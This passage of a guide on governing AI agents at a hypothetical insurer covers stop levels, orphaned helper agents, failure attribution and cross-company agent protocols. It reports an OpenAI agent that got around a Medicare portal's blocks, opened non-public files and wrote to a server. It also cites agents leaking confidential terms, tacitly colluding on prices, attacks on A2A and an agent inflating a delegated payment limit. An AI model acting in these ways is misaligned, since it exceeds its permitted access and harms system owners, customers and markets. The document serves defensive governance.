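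Reducing false alarms usually means missing more problems. Wang and colleagues designed MI9's sequence checks to miss a violation rather than halt legitimate work when events arrive too late, because they think a wrongful halt often does more harm. The opposite is probably true for the insurer's payments, since a payment that the software holds by mistake arrives a day late, whereas stolen money is rarely recovered.

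### Stopping the agents

Switching everything off at the first alarm can cause harm too, since claims stop halfway and claimants hear nothing. MI9 has four milder levels, and the insurer could use them as follows:

- Closer monitoring: the agents continue, and a person approves the riskier steps.
- No new plans: each agent finishes the claim it is working on and doesn't start another.
- Fewer tools: the payment agent loses its payment tool, while intake continues to accept claims.
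- Isolation: the agents work on a copy of the system with simulated responses, so that staff can study their behaviour safely.

If the intake agent has been misreading invoices since the morning, the third level is probably enough, because it protects the money at once and people can still report burst pipes.

Agents are harder to stop when they start other agents. After a storm, the insurer might add a coordinating agent that starts 30 helpers, each sending 12 emails an hour to ask plumbers for quotes. A manager sees that the emails include details of customers' illnesses and stops the coordinator. The helpers carry on because they have received no instruction to stop. Reid and colleagues call such helpers orphaned instances. With the coordinator gone, nobody receives their results, so the problem may be harder to see than before.

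| What the insurer has in place | Emails sent after 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Only the coordinator stops, and someone notices the helpers at noon | 720 |
| Each helper also expires at 10:30, an hour after it started | 180 |
| The helpers also share a limit of 100 emails an hour | 50 |
| A stop order reaches every helper within a minute | 6 at most |

Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinator pass the stop order on to all its helpers when it shuts down. In case the order doesn't arrive, they also recommend limits on how long each agent can run, and caps on the number of agents, their requests and the resources they use. A spending cap similarly limits the loss before anyone notices a problem.

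A coordinator that has crashed can't pass on an instruction to stop. The insurer should therefore use ordinary software to record which agent started which and to cancel the keys of the whole group. A helper without a valid key may still be running, but it can't send an email. The software must also refuse to start new helpers during a stop, or a helper that is still running could replace the ones that have stopped.

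### Going back, and working by hand

After a stop, the insurer may want to restore a saved state, such as last night's copy of the claim records. This affects only its own systems and can't recall emails or payments already sent, so staff have to compare the restored records with the bank's list of payments and the outgoing mail. Otherwise a claim paid after the copy was made will look unpaid, and the payment agent will pay it again. A payment reference that the bank accepts only once would prevent the second payment.

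The saved copy must also be older than the mistake. If an agent wrote a false note on Monday and the insurer discovers it on Thursday, Wednesday's copy still contains the note. Restoring Sunday's copy would remove the note, but also three days of good work on every other claim. Restoring only the affected claims is usually better, and the insurer can identify them if its log shows which agents read the note.

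Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to force a manual mode, in which people do the work. The insurer can't replace its agents this way for long. If a claim takes a person 30 minutes, 1,000 claims take 500 hours, which is a day's work for more than 80 people working six hours each. Ten handlers can deal with 120 claims a day. The system's owner therefore has to decide in advance which claims come first, such as those from people without heating or water, and what to tell everyone else. The handlers also need to be able to access policies and payment forms without the agents, and some practice in using them.

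### Finding the step that caused a failure

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an investigation can fail to identify a cause:

- The record is incomplete. The log shows that the claim record changed overnight but not which agent changed it.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find. The wrong amount appears in 14 places, and an investigator has to work out which came first and whether a later step should have caught it.
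- No decisive step exists. Each of the four agents asks the claimant one reasonable question, and after the fourth request in a week she gives up on a valid claim.

Better logs can fill the gaps in a record and make a decisive step easier to find. If there is no decisive step, the system's named owner is still responsible and can add a rule for the whole system, such as a limit on requests per claim.

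Even when a decisive step exists, which step it is depends on the definition. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if it was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. If the intake agent reads $1,250 as $12,500 and the assessment agent fails to make a required comparison with the invoice, the decisive step is at intake under the first definition and at assessment under the second, but the insurer has to fix both.

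Experts don't always agree on what caused a failure either. Agreement among Chen and colleagues' annotators was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as useful information instead of noise, since several readings of a failure may be technically reasonable.

### How well software finds the cause

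Reading long records takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent and step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs. Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step because one agent may act many times in a run (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

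Liao and colleagues' method traces how information passed between steps, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and uses a model to judge whether correcting each suspect step would have made the task succeed.

| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues: 58 from a hand-built system | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues: 126 from automatically assembled systems | 67% | 50% |
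| Chen and colleagues: 220 with full records, correct answer supplied | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues: the same runs, correct answer withheld | 59% | 26% |

Random guessing would have found the step in about 4% of the first group and 19% of the second. The methods are much better than chance, but they name the wrong step at least half the time. The last row is closest to the insurer's position, because an investigator often doesn't know at the start what the right decision would have been.

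Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, report a much higher figure for deliberately planted errors. Their software learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text tend to mark a decisive step. It found the exact step in 91% of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but in only 27% of 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. Planted errors may leave recognisable traces in the text that natural errors don't, so a supplier's accuracy on planted errors is weak evidence of how well its software will work on real incidents.

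The method also transfers poorly to new systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, it was right in 49.0% of the runs with planted errors. Always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4%.

A shortlist is more useful than a single answer. On another set of 126 natural failures, the software's first choice was right 37% of the time, but its top three included the right step 78% of the time. These runs had only about nine steps each, so three steps picked at random would have included the right one 35% of the time. An investigator could still save time by starting with the three suggestions, provided she keeps reading if none explains the failure.

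She can test a suspicion by correcting the suspect step and rerunning the claim from there. Chen and colleagues found that adding such reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 33%. One successful rerun is weak evidence, but if the claim goes wrong in nine of ten reruns with the original record and in one of ten with the corrected record, the original is very likely part of the cause.

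### From detection to notification

Suppose a customer calls on Monday to say that she has received $12,500 for a $1,250 invoice. The insurer shouldn't wait for a full explanation before it acts. Its staff could work in this order:

1. Stop further harm by taking away the payment tool.
2. Copy the logs, prompts and model versions before anyone changes them or an automatic deletion removes them.
3. Search for every claim that went through the same version of the intake agent, as well as the one in the complaint.
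4. Tell the people affected, and any regulator or partner that needs to know, what is known so far.
5. Correct the payments, repair the cause and test the whole system again.
6. Restart with a small number of claims.

Organisations often report incidents too late because they want to finish the investigation first. For breaches of personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it learns of the breach to tell the regulator, and lets it supply details later. The insurer can do the same for other incidents. On Monday, it can send customers a first message to tell them that some payments were wrong and that they shouldn't spend any overpayment, even if nobody yet knows what caused the errors.

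In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent's abilities by having it research public spending on medicine, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

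| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public | 98 |

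Both OpenAI and the Australian government failed to detect the access for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only in a review that it began after the attack on Hugging Face, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. The Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

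The next 30 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the access but the portal's owner didn't. OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security weaknesses. Services Australia took another five days to inform the national cyber-security agency. Information Age's later report, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), uses emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

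The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI says its agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company says it found no evidence of access to patient records. But nobody in the government could check that for 84 days. A website that keeps its logs for 60 days would have deleted the entries from 18 June more than three weeks before the email arrived. Anyone else who found the weakness may also have been able to use it.

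Delay would do more harm at the insurer, where a fault repeats. An agent that wrongly refuses three claims a day would affect 252 people in 84 days. If the insurer knew about the fault for the last 30 of those days, it could have prevented 90 of the refusals.

The insurer can prepare by keeping a list of contacts at each partner and regulator, with phone numbers that someone answers at night. Its contracts should require suppliers to report incidents within a fixed time of discovering them. It also needs its own address for incoming reports, monitored by staff, because the first person to notice a misbehaving agent may work for another company.

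### How little failure data is public

TechRadar notes that the agent's exact method of entry in the Medicare case is still not public, so owners of similar portals can't check for the same weakness. There may be good reasons to withhold the method while the portal remains exposed, but they are weaker once the owner has fixed the flaw.

Researchers face the same shortage. Who&When contains 184 failures and Chen and colleagues' collection contains 220, all from standard test tasks rather than companies' daily work. Wang and colleagues had to simulate their scenarios partly because the limited real records seldom include rare but serious failures. Kaptein and colleagues say they can't turn their rule scores into reliable probabilities until there are enough real records in which people have marked the violations.

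Companies have understandable reasons to keep failures private, since the records contain customers' data and an admission may damage a company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. The insurer could still publish a short account of each serious incident, without names or documents, that gives the agents' roles, the kind of mistake, how long it went unnoticed, and the control that caught it or should have. If 50 insurers each had one serious failure a year and exchanged such accounts, each could learn from 50 cases a year instead of one.

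## Working with agents run by other organisations

The insurer can inspect, change or stop any of its own four agents, but not another company's agent. Suppose the insurer starts paying repair firms directly, so that claimants don't have to pay upfront. Its payment agent now has to agree on prices and arrange work with a repair firm's agent. This puts the two companies in the second of Reid and colleagues' three tiers, where each governs its own agent under some shared rules.

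### What the insurer can no longer see or undo

The insurer doesn't know which model the repair firm's agent runs on, what instructions it has or whether they have changed. The insurer's log records the messages it sent and received, but not what the other agent did in between.

Both companies want the kitchen repaired, but the firm wants a high price and the insurer a low one.

Mistakes are also harder to correct once another organisation has acted on them. If the intake agent writes a wrong figure in a claim record, staff can restore the old record, but if the repair firm has already cut floorboards to size for a mistaken order, the insurer can only negotiate, go to an arbitrator or sue.

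In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person or company. Each agent had its own private files and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, such as contract negotiations and customer service, using models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

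Researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. Agents that noticed a contradiction often failed to act on it. In one case, a merchant told a shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, while a warehouse list showed units available. The shopping agent noted the conflict but still abandoned the purchase.

AI agents did much of the labelling, so the study may have missed some failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur, not how often. Still, the insurer should expect its payment agent to accept a repair firm's claim that the whole wall needs replacing.

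Agents also disclosed too much. Buyers' agents routinely told sellers about the buyers' private spending rules. In a dispute over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential details about what caused the failure. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping its price limit out of the payment agent's input and having ordinary software compare each quote with the limit.

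### One repair, two meanings of "authorised"

In the burst pipe claim, the claimant still needs a new kitchen wall and floor. The insurer uses "authorised" as card companies do, to mean it has reserved the money but not yet agreed to pay. The repair firm uses it to mean the customer has ordered the work.

| Time | What happens | Meaning at the insurer | Meaning at the repair firm |
|---|---|---|---|
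| Monday, 9:00 | The repair firm's agent quotes $6,000 | A quote to consider | An offer |
| Monday, 9:02 | The payment agent replies "authorised: $6,000" | Money is reserved while a claims handler decides on cover | The insurer has ordered the work |
| Monday, 9:03 | The repair firm's agent buys made-to-measure floorboards for $1,800 and books a drying company that charges $400 for cancelling | Nothing has happened | Work has begun |
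| Tuesday, 11:00 | The handler decides that the damage was gradual and refuses the wall and floor | The reservation ends at no cost | The insurer has cancelled an order and owes $2,200 |

Both agents did what their owners intended, and each company's log supports its own side of the dispute. A structured handoff wouldn't have helped, because the payment agent filled in the field correctly. As *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out, current protocols standardise the format of a message but don't ensure that both agents interpret it the same way.

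The companies could have prevented the loss by replacing "authorised" with two statuses, "money reserved" and "work ordered". They could also have required both agents to state the terms in fixed fields before either committed. The repair firm's version would have listed the insurer as liable for materials from Monday morning, and software could have stopped the order when the insurer's version didn't match. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, the agents that succeeded compared their terms line by line before filing them.

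A waiting period of more than 26 hours before irreversible purchases would also have worked, because the handler decided 26 hours after the payment agent's reply. A one-day wait would have ended two hours too early. But a wet wall gets worse during the wait, so the companies might exempt emergency drying that costs up to a fixed sum.

### Who can take which measure

| Who acts | Before a commitment | Afterwards |
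|---|---|---|
| The insurer alone | Caps what its agent may commit to; verifies the other side through contact details it already holds; has a person approve large or irreversible steps | Stops its own agent and pauses dealings with the firm |
| The insurer and the repair firm together | Define terms; agree on liability; test their agents together | Combine their records; follow an agreed procedure for disputes and incidents |
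| A platform that both use | Ties each agent to an accountable company; enforces message formats and waiting periods | Watches for patterns across companies; suspends or excludes agents |

The insurer can start on the first row without anyone's consent. It should cap the total value of its open commitments as well as the size of each one. For example, if it allows no more than $20,000 of unfinished work per repair firm, a misunderstanding that affects every order from one firm can't cost it more than that.

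The insurer can also build its own stand-ins for repair firms' agents, including dishonest ones, and test its payment agent against them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study of simulated markets, found that models differed in how easily others could manipulate them, and the differences in performance grew as markets became more complex. Testing with stand-ins is weaker than testing with the real agents, because the insurer has to guess how the real ones behave.

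The contract should specify who pays when a miscommunication between the agents causes a loss. One simple rule is to make a firm bear the cost of any materials it buys before both sides have confirmed the order, and to make the insurer pay for any cancellation after that. Under this rule, the repair firm would have lost the $2,200. The contract should also name an arbitrator and specify which records count as evidence, since each company can truthfully claim that its agent worked correctly.

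Each company can use a cryptographic key to sign the log of its own agent's actions. The signature commits the company to that version of events, so it can't quietly change the log later. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature doesn't prove that an action took place.

A platform can see patterns that no single participant can, and can exclude a firm whose agent repeatedly breaks agreements. Exclusion works only if the firm can't return under another name. A platform may also hesitate to exclude a firm that pays it high fees, so the insurer should find out how the platform handles complaints before relying on it.

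### What protocols between agents guarantee

A protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other, including across companies. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0.0 followed in March 2026, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, a project that promotes its own identity service for agents.

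| Question | What A2A provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the other agent? | A card that lists its operator, skills and address | Signing the card is optional, and nobody has to verify the skills |
| Who sent this request? | A way to authenticate the direct sender | Who started a chain of requests |
| May the sender do this? | A duty to check access on every operation | The rules for that check |
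| What does an approval cover? | A way to pause a task and ask for approval | What the approval allows, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
| What if work stops halfway? | A status such as "failed" or "cancelled" | How to undo the steps already taken |

The last gap extends beyond A2A. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that current protocols have no built-in way to clean up partial changes to a database. The gap around approvals is deliberate. A2A leaves each company, or whoever issues the credential, to define what an approval means, so two companies can follow A2A exactly and still disagree about what "authorised" means.

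In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found eleven attacks that would work even if everyone followed the A2A specification and switched on every optional safeguard. For example, because A2A doesn't carry the original requester's identity along a chain of agents, a dishonest agent in the middle can collect the credentials that others forward through it. They analysed the specification's text, so their results show gaps in the rules but not how often attackers exploit them.

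A company can add its own proof of authority on top of A2A. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested this with a simulated medical reimbursement. A patient's agent authorised up to €120, and the request went through a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Their checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering, and the full set took about five milliseconds, not counting network time. In the remaining case, a test of one component, the software checked who had passed on the authority but not whether it had been increased.

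A second experiment revealed a more serious weakness. The agents protected the authorisation with a shared secret key, which the hospital's agent used to raise the limit from €120 to €9,000. The altered request passed every check.

The insurer can avoid this by signing each order with a private key that it never shares. A drying company that the repair firm hires can then use the insurer's public key to confirm the $6,000 limit, but can't produce a valid order with a higher one. The drying company's software must also check that the cost of its own share of the work stays within that limit.

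### Whether sellers' agents keep prices high

If several repair firms let agents set their prices, the insurer may pay too much even if the firms never discuss prices. This can happen through tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by watching and responding to one another. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover tacit collusion between agents.

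The concern is older than language models. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published experiments with language-model agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that these agents charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude, and that small changes to the prompt greatly changed how much more they charged.

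The number and type of sellers also affect collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compared agents that valued future profits with agents that valued only current ones. Only the short-sighted agents priced competitively. The reported effect was +22% with two patient agents, +36% with three, +11% with four and +3% with five. Adding agents that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method, prevented lasting collusion over 1,000 rounds because the two types couldn't interpret each other's pricing.

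Tuning an agent for profit may make collusion more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), software repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts to raise profits. The agents then held prices steadier, even in markets they hadn't seen. A repair firm could cause the same effect without intending to, by keeping whichever prompt earned the most.

But high prices don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how sellers would react if one of them cut its price. Suppose two repair firms each do ten jobs a month at $6,000, and each job costs them $4,500. Each firm makes a profit of $15,000 a month. If one charges $5,900 and wins all 20 jobs, it makes a profit of $28,000 that month.

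If the other firm doesn't react, undercutting is profitable and the high price is unlikely to last. But if it responds by charging $4,500 for the next month, the first firm has to match that price and earns nothing that month. The first firm then earns $28,000 over the two months, compared with $30,000 if it had left its price alone. The threat of this response holds a cartel together, and you can't tell from a record of steady high prices whether the threat exists.

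Agents may also set poor prices simply because they are bad at trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which buyers and sellers make public offers, and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably among language-model agents than among people. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, models colluded only when their prompts encouraged it. With such prompts, some colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, competing sellers fixed or matched prices without being told to form a cartel.

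All the experiments with language models are artificial, with invented customers, simple products and usually only a few sellers. Real repair firms have limited staff, different costs and customers who ask their neighbours for recommendations. The results are enough reason for the insurer to watch for collusion, but it can't use them to work out how much it is overpaying.

An organisation buying from firms that use AI agents to set prices can protect itself with little effort by asking five firms for sealed quotes instead of three, not revealing rivals' prices, and regularly including a firm whose prices people set. It should also spread its orders across sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. Agents traded more than people had in the same experiment, but concentrated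 their trade on fewer sellers.

### Dealing with agents that nobody vouches for

Some agents will contact the insurer from outside any shared platform and without a contract in place. A claimant may use an agent in her browser, and a plumber may use one he downloaded last week. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in this open environment.

The insurer can strictly limit what its own agent is allowed to do. The agent might be allowed to accept documents and answer questions about a claim's progress, but not to agree on a price, follow a link the other agent supplies or send money. These limits work even if the other agent is hostile, because it can get so little from the insurer's agent. But they also prevent the plumber's agent from negotiating with the insurer's agent, so a person has to handle any negotiation.

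Alternatively, the insurer can give its agent more freedom and rely on public standards that other companies adopt voluntarily. The agent would verify the plumber's digital credentials and look up what earlier customers reported. Technical standards for credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organisation that issues credentials to agents. They also know of no reputation system in use that reliably resists fake identities.

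Moltbook, a social network for agents, shows how easily one person can create many such identities. Security researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, nearly 90 agents per person. A hundred agents' good reviews of a plumber could therefore come from two people. Another assessment found 506 prompt injection attempts on the site in 72 hours.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. This can help to establish who is paying, but not whether, for example, a plumber's work is any good.

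The tightly limited agent is the better choice for now for anything that moves money. The insurer can still check credentials where they exist, as long as a missing or false one can't lead to a payment.

### Risks that one organisation can't remove

| Risk | Why the insurer can't remove it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents have no trusted identity | It can issue identities only to its own agents | A standards body with government funding |
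| Agents invent their reputations | It doesn't run the sites that collect reviews | Platforms that jointly link accounts to their owners |
| Sellers' agents collude tacitly | It sees only the quotes it receives | Marketplaces that see all prices, and competition authorities |
| Many agents react in the same way at once | Each agent may be working normally | Platforms and market regulators, through delays and automatic pauses |
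| A faulty tool spreads errors to many companies | It doesn't control its suppliers' suppliers | Tool registries that check and withdraw tools |

Let's Encrypt is a precedent for solving the identity problem. It issues free certificates to websites automatically and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Reid and colleagues think a standards body and a government could together create an equivalent for agents, but none has taken on the task.

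If the insurer cuts its premium by $10, agents might move thousands of customers to it overnight. If it then raises the price to slow the rush, the agents might move them all away again. Automated trading contributed to a similar feedback loop in the American stock market in 2010, which temporarily wiped out about $1 trillion in value. Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast, but a pause on one insurance comparison site wouldn't stop agents from using another.

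Stopping a failure that has spread across several platforms would require their operators to act together. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan this, and that an operator who halted everything might not be legally protected against claims for the interruption. Only legislators can settle the question of legal protection, but insurers and repair firms can agree on what "authorised" means without waiting for them. Their trade associations could set the definition in a standard contract.
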